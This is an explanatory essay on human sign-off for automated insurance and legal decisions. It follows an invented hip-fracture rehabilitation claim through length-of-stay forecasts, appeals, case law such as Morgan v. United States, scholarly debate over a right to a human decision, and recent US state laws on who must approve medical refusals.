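# Human sign-off on automated decisions in insurance and law, and who answers for them on appeal

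## How an automated assessment becomes a decision and then an appeal

Sign-off is a person's approval of a decision before it takes effect, and it makes that person the decision's recorded author. Doctors sign off on treatment refusals for health insurers, officials sign off on benefit refusals for public bodies, and judges sign judgments. Insurers, public bodies and some courts now use software for some of the work before the signature, such as reading the file, comparing the case with earlier ones and proposing a result. Many laws still require a person to approve a refusal, and often require a different person to decide the appeal.

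The process is easiest to follow in American health insurance, where companies review enormous numbers of treatment requests. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, distinguishes three points at which an insurer may review a request: before treatment (prior authorization), during it (concurrent review) and after it (retrospective review). At each point, the reviewer usually considers medical necessity, which means whether the patient needs the treatment. Most health policies make medical necessity a condition of payment. An adverse determination is an insurer's decision to refuse, reduce or end payment for something the policyholder requested.

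In Medicare Advantage, private companies run Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, under contract with the government. In 2022 these companies received more than 46 million prior authorization requests and refused about 3.4 million (7.4%) wholly or partly, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

### One invented claim

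Suppose a woman breaks her hip. Surgeons repair it, and her hospital doctor orders therapy in a rehabilitation home, which American insurers call a skilled nursing facility. Hospital staff enter the order, the diagnosis and the clinical notes into the insurer's online portal. The insurer compares them with its coverage rules and approves the admission.

Software then forecasts the length of her stay from her age, her diagnosis and how well she can walk, wash and dress. It searches the records of earlier patients for those who most resemble her, works out how long they stayed and returns a forecast of 14 days. That figure describes the group, and a forecast made on day one would not reflect a wound infection she developed on day nine.

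While she recovers, the home sends progress notes to the insurer, where a nurse carries out the concurrent review. On day 12 the nurse views the notes and the forecast on the same screen and recommends ending payment. The file goes to a doctor who works for the insurer. The doctor can agree, allow more days or ask the home for more information. Here the doctor agrees, and that approval is the sign-off. The insurer then sends an adverse determination, a letter under the doctor's name, to tell the patient that she no longer needs daily skilled care and that payment will stop on day 14.

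She now has to leave the facility, pay for further care herself or object. If she leaves, she may well get therapy at home, which is far cheaper for the insurer. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used traditional Medicare spending in 2022 to put the average cost of a skilled nursing facility stay at about $14,650 and that of 30 days of home health visits at about $1,907.

The patient files an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider its own decision. The insurer receives her letter, her doctor's objections and the latest therapy notes, and a reviewer either restores payment or upholds the refusal. If the refusal stands, she can ask for external review, a fresh decision by a reviewer independent of the insurer. KFF credits the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, with extending both rights across private health coverage.

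The appeal route depends on the kind of plan the patient has. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects, or fails to answer in time, passes automatically to an independent entity that the government hires. From there the patient can go on to a hearings office, an appeals council and finally a federal judge. Appeals over the end of nursing-facility care have a faster procedure. The insurer has to prove in these cases that stopping care was correct, according to *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

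A real forecast closely resembles the invented one. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained a document from naviHealth, a company that managed care after hospital stays for several insurers. The document concerns a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019, and appears to project a stay of 16.6 days based on the experience of "similar patients". The patient's attorney told the Subcommittee that naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. Matching dates in one case do not show how the reviewer reached the refusal. Patients have since sued insurers over software of this kind.

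CMS allows insurers to predict a patient's length of stay with software, but they may not end care on the prediction alone. Before issuing the notice, the insurer must reassess the patient and establish that she will no longer need that level of care when payment stops. In a Medicare Advantage plan, the hypothetical refusal would be proper only if someone had reassessed her after the prediction and before the insurer issued the notice.

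### Where the software stands, and where the person stands

A program can sort cases into queues, recommend a result that a person adopts or rejects, or decide on a result that takes effect without anyone's approval. The same 14-day forecast could be used in all three ways. If the insurer uses it to choose which patients the nurse looks at first, the program is sorting. If the forecast triggers an alert proposing that coverage end on day 14, the program is recommending. If the payment system stops paying on day 14 unless an employee steps in, the program has decided, even when a doctor's name is on the letter.

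Real systems mix these roles. In 2021 a committee at UnitedHealthcare, the largest insurer in the Senate inquiry, considered a model that marked requests either "auto approved", which settled them, or "force pended", which sent them to a review team. It sorted them by how often the company refused the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and the labour that an automatic approval would save. The committee also approved a tool that pointed clinicians to the relevant evidence in a file. Its minutes described the tool as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial", and in internal tests the tool cut six to ten minutes from each review.

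The doctor who signs off looks at every proposed refusal before it takes effect. The reviewer on appeal sees only the refusals that patients challenge, but also has the patient's answer to the insurer's reasons, which the signing doctor lacked. In 2022, patients sought reconsideration of fewer than 10% of refused Medicare Advantage requests, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The sign-off was therefore the last human check on the great majority of refusals.

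### Why software may approve but only a person may refuse

Many insurers let software approve a request on its own but leave refusals to people. Insurers that build such systems told the Senate inquiry that the software may only approve requests and that a physician must make any final refusal on medical grounds. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint standard-setting body, contains similar accounts from insurers. One described a model that either approves a request or sends it to a human reviewer, and another forbids its vendors to automate refusals. Some US states now require by statute that a person decide refusals, and KFF reports that many insurers voluntarily pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals made on clinical grounds.

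Insurers approve most requests, and an approval may only require matching the file to a coverage rule. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers clearly approvable requests well suited to automation, which would shorten delays and free reviewers for harder cases. Refusing a request on medical grounds takes more work because the reviewer has to be satisfied that nothing in the patient's circumstances meets the criteria.

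The insurer and, through premiums, its other customers pay for an unjustified approval, but an unjustified refusal also leaves a sick person without the treatment, and it stands unless that person objects. Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. That figure overstates how often insurers are wrong, since patients and doctors presumably appeal the stronger cases. A federal inspection of a sample of requests refused in 2019, summarised by the Senate staff, is a better guide. It found that 13% met Medicare's rules, a rate that would mean 84,812 wrongful refusals across the whole year.

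Unjustified approvals also do harm. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) cites research suggesting that prior authorization can lower costs without worsening care. An insurer that automates approvals therefore has to choose the level of certainty required for approval. One insurer in the NAIC survey described a vendor's program that estimates the probability that a request meets the test of medical necessity and approves the request if that probability is above a fixed threshold.

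A little arithmetic shows where a cost-minded insurer would put that threshold. Let p be the estimated probability that the request is justified, A the cost of an unjustified approval and R the cost of a human review, and assume that the human reviewer makes no mistakes. Skipping the review saves money when

(1 − p) × A < R, that is, when p > 1 − R/A.

Suppose a review costs $100. For a $500 scan, the software can approve alone once p exceeds 80%. For a $14,650 nursing-facility stay, p must exceed 99.3%. Expensive care therefore goes to human reviewers far more often, even if the software is equally accurate for both. The formula leaves out the patient's loss from a wrongful refusal because reviewers are assumed to make no mistakes. In practice, the risk of that loss depends on the quality of the human review.

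CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many admissions the company thought it should refuse. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the company's documents put the rate of these "Mistake" approvals ten times higher for care after a hospital stay than for admissions to acute hospitals.

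Refusals can also rise when only people make them. Early tests of UnitedHealthcare's sorting model produced faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", which the company attributed to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the extra refusals were corrections, but the minutes don't show whether the company was right. Mello and colleagues worry that a software-written summary may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to scrutinize most closely any tool that could wrongly indicate that a request can't be approved.

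A length-of-stay forecast fits poorly with the asymmetric design, in which software can approve alone but a person must sign any refusal. Software could approve 14 days on its own, but that approval also sets the day on which the insurer will next consider refusing.

### How widely insurers use such software

The best count of insurers using artificial intelligence comes from the survey behind the NAIC report, which sixteen US states ran online between November 2024 and January 2025 under their legal powers to examine insurers (NAIC, 2025). The states selected companies that did business in at least one of them and had earned more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023, plus companies with a significant share of a relevant market. Of the 93 that responded, 78 (84%) were using artificial intelligence or machine learning.

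That headline figure covers marketing and fraud detection as well as decisions about treatment. It also uses a broad definition of AI that includes generalized linear models, a long-established statistical technique, but excludes simple scorecards that apply fixed rules. Mello and colleagues report from the same survey that 37% of insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44% for processing claims and 56% for utilization management, the broader practice of checking whether patients need the care they receive.

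The asymmetry between approval and refusal shows clearly in the answers on prior authorization. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo by the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the work, gives the number of companies that were using, planning or exploring AI for each purpose:

| Type of policy | Companies selling it | AI to review requests for approval | AI to review requests for denial |
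|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 (68%) | 9 (12%) |
| Small employer | 67 | 47 (70%) | 7 (10%) |
| Large employer | 66 | 45 (68%) | 5 (8%) |
| Student | 18 | 14 (78%) | 2 (11%) |

Fewer companies had systems in operation. Among sellers of individual policies, 29 were using one for approvals and four for denials. The question did not distinguish software that denies a request from software that flags it for a person who may deny it. NAIC also asked what share of each company's algorithms ran without human intervention. Of the 84 companies that answered, 54 said none and 21 said 5%. One respondent objected to "a very poorly worded inquiry" that could cover an email program's spelling checker.

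The companies reported these practices themselves, and their answers are not always consistent. In another part of the survey, only 18 companies reported any AI in production for prior authorization. The survey also left out Medicare Advantage and the self-funded employer plans that, according to KFF, cover most workers with insurance through their jobs. Comparisons with other kinds of insurance are even less reliable. Humphreys compares the 92% of health insurers using, planning or exploring AI with 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers, but the car and home surveys used a narrower definition. The commissioner also acknowledged, in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*, that the time between the surveys skews the numbers.

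We can't tell from such counts what happened on day 14 of the rehabilitation claim. The woman with the broken hip needs to know who decided to stop paying: the doctor who signed, the insurer that employs the doctor, or the people who built the forecast into the insurer's routine. She also needs to know who must reconsider the refusal, how independent that person must be of the one who made it, and who answers for the mistake if she did need more time in the home. Anyone whose pension or benefit an official had refused with the help of a similar program would have the same questions.

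## Why the law wants a person to answer for a decision

A doctor's name on the letter that ends payment on day 14 gives the patient someone to argue with and, if the refusal was careless, someone to blame. Lawyers argued for having such a person long before software read case files. Most of their arguments concern public officials and judges, and apply to a private insurer only where a statute or contract extends them. The arguments are independent, so more accurate software can undermine one without affecting another.

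### A power given to a particular office-holder

When a legislature gives a power to a named office-holder, such as a minister or a benefits officer, it chooses who will use that power. Common-law courts infer that the office-holder can't pass the power to someone else unless the statute allows it. The same reasoning extends to software. If a statute lets a benefits officer refuse a pension and a program issues the refusals, no one the legislature chose has made the decision. Courts in Australia and France have already considered whether this reasoning applies to software.

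A new statute authorising automatic decisions would remove this objection, so the delegation argument leaves the choice to the legislature. Automating court decisions by statute is harder, because constitutions commonly give judicial power to judges. Paar (2026) argues that accommodating AI judges would take "a radical reconceptualization of the judiciary's role in democratic societies".

Officials can also delegate without noticing, when programmers turn a regulation into code. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, describes how programmers working on American welfare systems distorted the rules they were translating, so that agencies refused benefits under rules that no agency had adopted. Citron wanted the systems to keep audit trails and hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on a program's output. She also advised agencies not to automate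 decisions that call for discretion. A person who signs off on a decision can do little about a mistranslated rule if they can't see which rule the program applied.

### The one who decides must hear

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order that capped what market agencies could charge for trading livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The agencies filed fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their written arguments, and knew the case only from talking to department employees. An Acting Secretary had listened to the oral argument but did not make the decision.

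In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the agencies had not received the "full hearing" the statute required if their allegations were true, and sent the case back for a lower court to find out. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Hearing could mean reading, and assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the officer who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified them.

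The Court distinguished this duty from the question of delegation. If the Secretary had assigned the whole case to the Assistant Secretary, who then heard the argument and made the order, the only issue would have been whether the Secretary could delegate it. Instead, the Secretary took responsibility for the order without hearing any of the argument, which was made to an official who took no responsibility for the order.

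The order included the words "careful consideration of the entire record". The justices refused to treat them as conclusive, since officials could then satisfy the statute simply by saying they had considered the evidence. They also explained that courts defer to an official's findings of fact on the assumption that the official has looked at the evidence and drawn conclusions from it conscientiously. On that reasoning, courts should not defer to findings that an official signed without looking at the evidence.

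When the case came back two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court held the order void in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). In 1941 the Court made the principle hard to enforce by disapproving of questioning the Secretary in court about how he had reached his decision. Someone who suspects that an official signed a decision without reviewing it usually has to prove it from documents.

*Morgan* does not bind a doctor who works for an insurer, because it concerned a public official under a particular statute, and the justices contrasted that official's task with ordinary administration. It still offers a sensible test for the rehabilitation claim. Under that test, software may sift the progress notes for the doctor, much as subordinates sifted evidence for the Secretary. But a doctor who looks only at the forecast and the nurse's recommendation is in the position the Secretary allegedly occupied.

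The Court described a duty that binds the decider "in good conscience". Software owes no duties, so a program that processes every page of the record would probably not count as having heard the case, even though it might well process more of the file than a busy doctor would read.

### Reasons need someone who holds them

A written reason lets the person affected check the result, and it commits the decision-maker to treating later similar cases the same way. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer called reason-giving "a way of opening a conversation rather than forestalling one". Huq (2020) quotes this phrase in *A Right to a Human Decision* but disputes what follows from it. The person affected can have that conversation only with someone who can defend, qualify or withdraw the reason.

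Nevada's plan to use generative AI in disputes over unemployment benefits tests this idea. The tool described in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) reads the hearing transcript and the documents, then drafts a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee signs or revises the draft. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

Many judges already sign opinions that their law clerks drafted. They make the reasons their own by checking them against the evidence and being ready to defend them. Five minutes gives a referee little time to check a transcript. The Nevada plan also has the state agency investigate the discrepancy whenever a referee disagrees with the tool, while a referee who agrees only has to sign.

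Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the value of reasons means a human must decide. States often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation, and trial judges rule on objections in a word. Huq also argues that software has reasons behind it, because its designers chose what to predict, which data to use and how to correct the model. In Huq's view, those choices are harder to rewrite afterwards than a judge's explanation.

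That is a fair account of why a forecasting program works as it does in general, but it doesn't tell the woman with the broken hip why her wound infection made no difference.

### Rules and unusual cases

Legislators write rules for the cases they can foresee. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe how officials who deal directly with the public handle the other cases by adapting a policy to each person's circumstances as they apply it. Software instead places each person on one side or the other of a boundary, and its makers correct the boundary only after an unusual case has gone wrong.

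Huq has two answers. The first is that many rules deliberately limit which facts are relevant. A driver's skill can matter under a duty to "drive reasonably", but not under a limit of 50 miles per hour. A reviewer applying a closed rule like the speed limit can do nothing with unexpected facts. This answer is weaker for medical necessity, which is an open standard.

Officials can also use discretion badly. The freedom that lets them help a deserving claimant also lets them be harsher on one they dislike. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities.

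Discretion also lets judges and officials gradually change what a rule means as they meet new situations. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that combining human judges with AI could keep the law fixed in the form that the system encodes. Huq accepts that a program needs its goal fully specified in advance and that human decisions can keep legal criteria open to revision. But Huq replies that a political system can provide for revision elsewhere, without giving each individual a right to a human decision.

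### Someone to question and to sanction

A court can cross-examine an official, an employer can dismiss one, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence. None of these measures works on software, but a court can fine the company that uses the software or order the company to pay damages. The need for someone to penalise therefore doesn't by itself explain why a human being should have to answer for a decision.

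One reason is that a person whose licence or reputation is at risk has a motive to object before signing. That motive is useful only if they have the time and authority to do so. Otherwise, the person who signs can merely be blamed for a decision that others made.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), object that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They distinguish several jobs the human might do: correct errors, take over when the system fails, justify the result, protect the dignity of the person affected, bear responsibility or slow the process down. The arrangements needed depend on the job, since catching errors requires training and access to the file but merely bearing responsibility does not.

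Sanctions can't fully explain why the law wants a person to answer for a decision, since people generally can't sue a judge over an honest mistake. Judges answer for their work mainly by publishing their reasons and having other judges review them.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day stand trial under the same law, and decides with that knowledge. Software could not be in that position, however accurate it became. The argument suits criminal courts best. It is weaker where the roles would rarely reverse in practice, as when a well-paid official who will probably never need housing assistance decides someone else's claim for it.

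### Why the arguments weigh more on appeal

When an insurer first considers a request, it has a file and a set of criteria but no objection to answer. After a refusal, the patient can object to something specific. The letter might say that she walks without help, when her therapist recorded on day 11 that she needs a walking frame. An appeal reviewer who repeats the original letter has not answered that objection.

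The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication is defined by the special form of participation it gives the affected person, who can present proofs and reasoned arguments. He argued that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the integrity of the process. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) recounts Fuller's view and also cites Jeremy Waldron, for whom legal procedure treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to them.

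*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) addresses what an objection should have to show before it overturns an automated result. It begins by separating two responses to a refusal. A loan applicant who accepts that the refusal was right can pay off other debts and apply again, which the technical literature calls recourse. An applicant who thinks the refusal was wrong wants to contest it.

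Their model of the decision is simple. The organisation wants to know a fact that it can't observe, such as whether an applicant will repay. A program estimates the probability p(x) of that fact from the applicant's recorded features x, and the organisation approves if

p(x) > τ,

where the threshold τ reflects how much risk of error it accepts. A refusal can misjudge the fact itself, as when the applicant would have repaid. It can also misjudge what the applicant's true features warrant at that threshold, because the record or the model is faulty.

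Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an organisation to reverse itself by its own standards. All three could arise in the rehabilitation claim:

- **Incorrect information.** The file records that the patient walks unaided, and she doesn't.
- **Neglected evidence.** The forecast took no account of the wound infection.
- **Conflicting models.** Another program with an equally good record forecasts 21 days for her instead of 14.

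Common tools for explaining AI decisions don't supply this evidence, because they show how the output would change if the inputs changed. That can reveal that the model errs somewhere among similar cases, but not that it erred in hers.

Software could correct a wrong entry and run the forecast again. But someone must have the authority to decide that the infection outweighs the forecast, and the patient must be able to make that argument to them. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, therefore propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They note that American proposals concentrate on checking systems in advance, and they want the individual right added to those checks.

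Some systems involve a person only on appeal. Crootof describes a reported Estonian project in which an algorithm would decide contract claims of up to €7,000 from uploaded documents, with appeals going to a human judge. Such a system relies on people to challenge mistaken decisions, and few Medicare Advantage patients challenged theirs.

### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

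Huq concludes that all these interests together don't justify a general right to a human decision. The argument covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on bail and welfare, but excludes most trials. People design and train every program used for these decisions, so Huq takes the right to mean human judgment after the program has classified someone.

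Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, tells a story that makes such a right attractive. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and the authorities denied her federal housing assistance until one conscientious employee looked into it. Huq also imagines "Elizabeth Taylors" whose claims the program correctly refused. They will appeal too, and some will win. Money and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merit of the claim. A reviewer can't easily tell honest applicants from dishonest ones, so review may add more errors than it removes. Reviewing single cases also takes time away from repairing the program for everyone.

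The point is easier to assess with symbols. Let w be the share of appealed refusals that were wrong, c the share of those that reviewers put right, and f the share of correct refusals that reviewers mistakenly overturn. Appeals reduce the total number of errors when

w × c > (1 − w) × f.

Suppose that 13% of appealed refusals were wrong, the rate federal inspectors found among Medicare Advantage refusals in general, and that reviewers corrected 80% of those errors. Appeals would then reduce errors only if reviewers overturned fewer than about 12% of the correct refusals. If half the appealed refusals were wrong, that limit would rise to 80%.

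Some errors also do more harm than others. If a wrongful refusal did three times as much harm as an unjustified payment, the limit in the 13% case would be about 36%. Huq's objection is therefore strongest where few appeals have merit and a mistaken reversal is dangerous, as when a court releases a violent defendant on bail. It is weaker when the appeal is about paying for two weeks of nursing care.

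Several scholars reject the comparison between fallible people and improving machines. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that decisions about human beings involve "special emotional and moral considerations", which counting errors leaves out. Huq partly agrees, and thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. That exception could be large, because deciding whether a patient "needs" another week of therapy requires a judgment about how much risk of a fall is acceptable, and past data alone can't settle that.

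Huq and defenders of hearings disagree more deeply about what the state or insurer owes to one person. Since every system makes some mistakes, Huq asks whether the system that classified Catherine Taylor was flawed. A defender of hearings would answer that she had a good objection and was entitled to a reply, however low the overall error rate. Huq concedes in a footnote that there may be no complete answer to one version of this view, the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan's claim that the law's moral authority over citizens depends on their participation.

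Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. Courts would enforce it against programs that are trained on flawed data or fall short of common industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports this approach. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) likewise concludes that Europe's version of the right to a human decision has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity. It proposes protecting people's agency through other legal means as well as human review.

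### Justified authority and public acceptance

"Legitimate" can mean that an authority is entitled to decide, or that people accept its decisions. The 1938 opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* covered both senses when it called a fair hearing essential to an order's legal validity and to "the maintenance of public confidence". People may resent a well-justified procedure, or be content with one in which nobody has read the file. Experiments can measure legitimacy only in the second sense, as acceptance.

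In Chen and colleagues' 2022 article, Americans read about a fictional man, John Smith, who was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow how the decision was made. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. The second experiment used only the bail story.

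| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment (1,710 people) | Effect on fairness rating, second experiment (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Understandable instead of opaque decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

A hearing raised the fairness ratings of both machine and human judges, and the second experiment found no clear difference in the size of the effect between the two. Together, a hearing and an understandable decision raised ratings by about as much as using an algorithm lowered them. A machine judge that offers both would therefore seem roughly as fair as a human judge who offers neither, but less fair than a human judge who offers both.

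Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of people's preference for human judges than beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the judge understood him. This counts against the idea that the public shares Fuller's view of participation. However, the participants were reading about a stranger, and people who lose their own cases might care more about having a voice.

Most real systems combine software with a human signature. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement on 7,651 people, again with decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. According to an NJB seminar notice of the same title, participants judged a court run by an algorithm, a human court, or a human judge with algorithmic help, and the human's review was either thorough or brief. Adding the human judge, even with minimal review,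 closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants and partially among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues conclude from this result that if people can't tell a thorough review from a token one, or don't mind the difference, an organisation can get automated decisions accepted just by having a person sign them. They call this risk "human-washing".

Other studies suggest that involving a human does not always reassure people. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city looks for illegal rentals. The participants considered a human working with software more able and more benevolent than software alone. But the researchers also cite two earlier experiments, one of them their own, in which having a human oversee the software's decisions, or only the uncertain ones, made no significant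 difference to perceived fairness.

Earlier research found that people appealing a decision made by software generally want a human to review it. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suspected that this is because people expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, participants who wanted more control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued contact with the reviewer because it let them exert influence and make sure the reviewer understood.

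The preference for a human decider can support either side of the argument. Fuller wanted a decider whom good arguments could move, and a patient with new therapy notes needs one. But people like Elizabeth Taylor in Huq's example want a reviewer they can win over.

People do not always choose a human decision-maker. In the survey behind Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, respondents chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time across a number of common decisions. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article, found that consumers were especially receptive to algorithms that had a practical advantage over a human.

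### What greater accuracy would change

Public acceptance of automated decisions is likely to shift as software improves. If people favour human judges mainly because they think humans are more accurate, published error rates could change their minds. According to The Regulatory Review, the public may eventually call for decisions by artificial intelligence.

The case for discretion also weakens in part. Software that reads the full clinical notes can detect a wound infection that a day-one forecast misses, and may do so more reliably than a tired reviewer. But it has no more right than anyone else to decide how much risk a patient should bear. If reviewers skim files that a program reads in full, the duty to consider the evidence could even become an argument for using software.

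Huq wrote in 2020 mainly about programs that predict outcomes from past data, whereas the Nevada tool drafts an analysis of the individual claim. Better drafts would tell the claimant more about the reasons for a decision, but they would not by themselves show that the referee who signed it had examined the claim or would stand by those reasons.

The argument from delegation does not depend on accuracy, since a program that never erred would still lack a power that the legislature gave to someone else. The same is true of the arguments from sanctions and from the reversible roles of judge and judged. But if the person makes more mistakes than the software, a legislature that keeps the person for these reasons accepts some additional wrongful refusals in order to have someone who answers for them.

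The law could reduce that burden by making a senior official answer for the program's overall performance instead of having someone sign each case. The official could face questions about error rates and lose the job if those rates were too high. But the official could not tell the woman with the broken hip why her infection did not count unless someone had looked at her file.

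## Who must sign an insurer's refusal

Several American states require a clinician to decide each medical refusal, rather than making one senior official answer for a program's overall record. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an article for the insurance industry, counts seven states that passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions, and more than a dozen states with such laws in total.

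Legislators drafting such a law must decide which refusals it covers, who is qualified to make them, and what that person must examine. They must also decide how independent of the software the person's judgement must be and what record the insurer keeps of the person's part in the decision.

Six state laws show how much the results vary. The Illinois General Assembly's *215 ILCS 134/85* (2024) reserves medical refusals for a "clinical peer". The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has two short sections and does not mention software. The other four are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), the Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026).

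| Enacted by | Effective | Who must decide or approve a medical refusal | What that person must examine | How letters identify that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature | 1 January 2025 | Licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Treating provider's recommendation, medical history, individual circumstances | Name and direct telephone number, in the provider's letter |
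| Illinois General Assembly | 1 January 2025 | Clinical peer | Not specified | Not specified |
| Washington Legislature | 11 June 2026 | Licensed physician or other licensed health professional | Same three things as in California | Credentials and specialty, in the patient's and provider's letters |
| Arizona Legislature | After 30 June 2026 | The insurer's medical director | "The denial" | Not specified |
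| Iowa Legislature | 1 July 2026 for the limit on software; 1 January 2027 for the reviewer | Physician in the requesting doctor's specialty or a similar one | Not specified for a first refusal | Signature and credentials, in documents for the provider |
| Colorado General Assembly | 1 January 2027 | Licensed clinician or other regulated professional competent in the clinical issues | The denial and the plan's terms of coverage | Not specified |

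The California date comes from XiFin's *Billing Beat* (2024), a medical-billing newsletter. Iowa has two dates because its rules on who decides and who signs apply only to requests made from January 2027 onward, although summaries of the law, including RISE Health's, give July 2026 for the whole law.

Iowa's is the only one of the six that requires a signature. The reviewer who refuses a request must sign a statement of the specific reasons and criteria, which goes to the provider who asked for the treatment. The provider also receives an attestation of the reviewer's training, which leaves out "any personal identifiable information" even though the statement is signed.

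In California, the treating doctor learns the name of the professional responsible for the refusal and can phone that person directly, but the letter to the patient need not include the name. Refusal letters in Washington describe the credentials of whoever "had clinical oversight over the determination", which could mean a supervisor who never opened the file.

Colorado focuses on records of the software. Insurers must keep audit logs and tell regulators which steps use AI and whether a person must approve refusals. A regulator could probably use those logs to reconstruct what the program produced on day 12 of the rehabilitation claim, but the logs would not necessarily show what the doctor read.

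### Which refusals need a clinician

California's rule has the widest reach. A clinician must decide any refusal, delay or change of treatment based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity, whether the insurer reviews the request before, during or after treatment. In a health plan under California's rules, that would include the decision to stop paying for the rehabilitation home on day 14. The insurer also could not end the care until it had told the treating provider and that provider had agreed to a care plan. This would give the patient's side some influence before payment stopped, without an appeal.

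Arizona's text covers only a "denial" of a claim and a "direct denial" of prior authorization. An insurer that approves seven days when the doctor asked for fourteen could argue that it hasn't denied anything. Iowa's legislators addressed this by including "downgrades", which means treating an urgent request as an ordinary one or substituting a lower level of care. Washington's rule concerns prior authorization, so it may not apply when an insurer stops paying for care that has already begun.

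The laws also differ on whether the insurer's technology matters. In Arizona and Illinois, a clinician must make the decision regardless of how the insurer arrived at the proposed refusal. Colorado's rule applies only to organisations that use an AI system to review treatment. The scope of such a rule depends heavily on how it defines AI. Washington's definition covers machine learning and related techniques, so its standards for the software would not apply to a program that flags every stay longer than 14 days, although a clinician must still decide on the refusal. California's standards extend to any "algorithm, or other software tool".

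### The signer's qualifications and the file

Iowa and Illinois both require a specialist, but they determine the specialty differently. In Iowa, a physician who refuses another physician's request must practise in the same or a similar specialty as the requester and have the training to treat the condition. The Illinois General Assembly's *215 ILCS 134/10* defines a clinical peer by the specialty that typically manages the condition or treatment under review.

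A hospital doctor ordered therapy for the woman with the broken hip. Iowa's rule would require a reviewer who has a similar hospital practice and knows how to treat a hip fracture. Under the Illinois rule, a doctor who specialises in rehabilitation might be the better match. Arizona's medical director could come from any specialty, since the law sets no further qualification. California, Washington and Colorado also allow health professionals who are not doctors to refuse treatment within their competence.

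Besides being qualified, the reviewer must know about the patient's wound infection. California and Washington require the clinician to decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A glance at the forecast and the nurse's recommendation would not be enough, as under the *Morgan* test.

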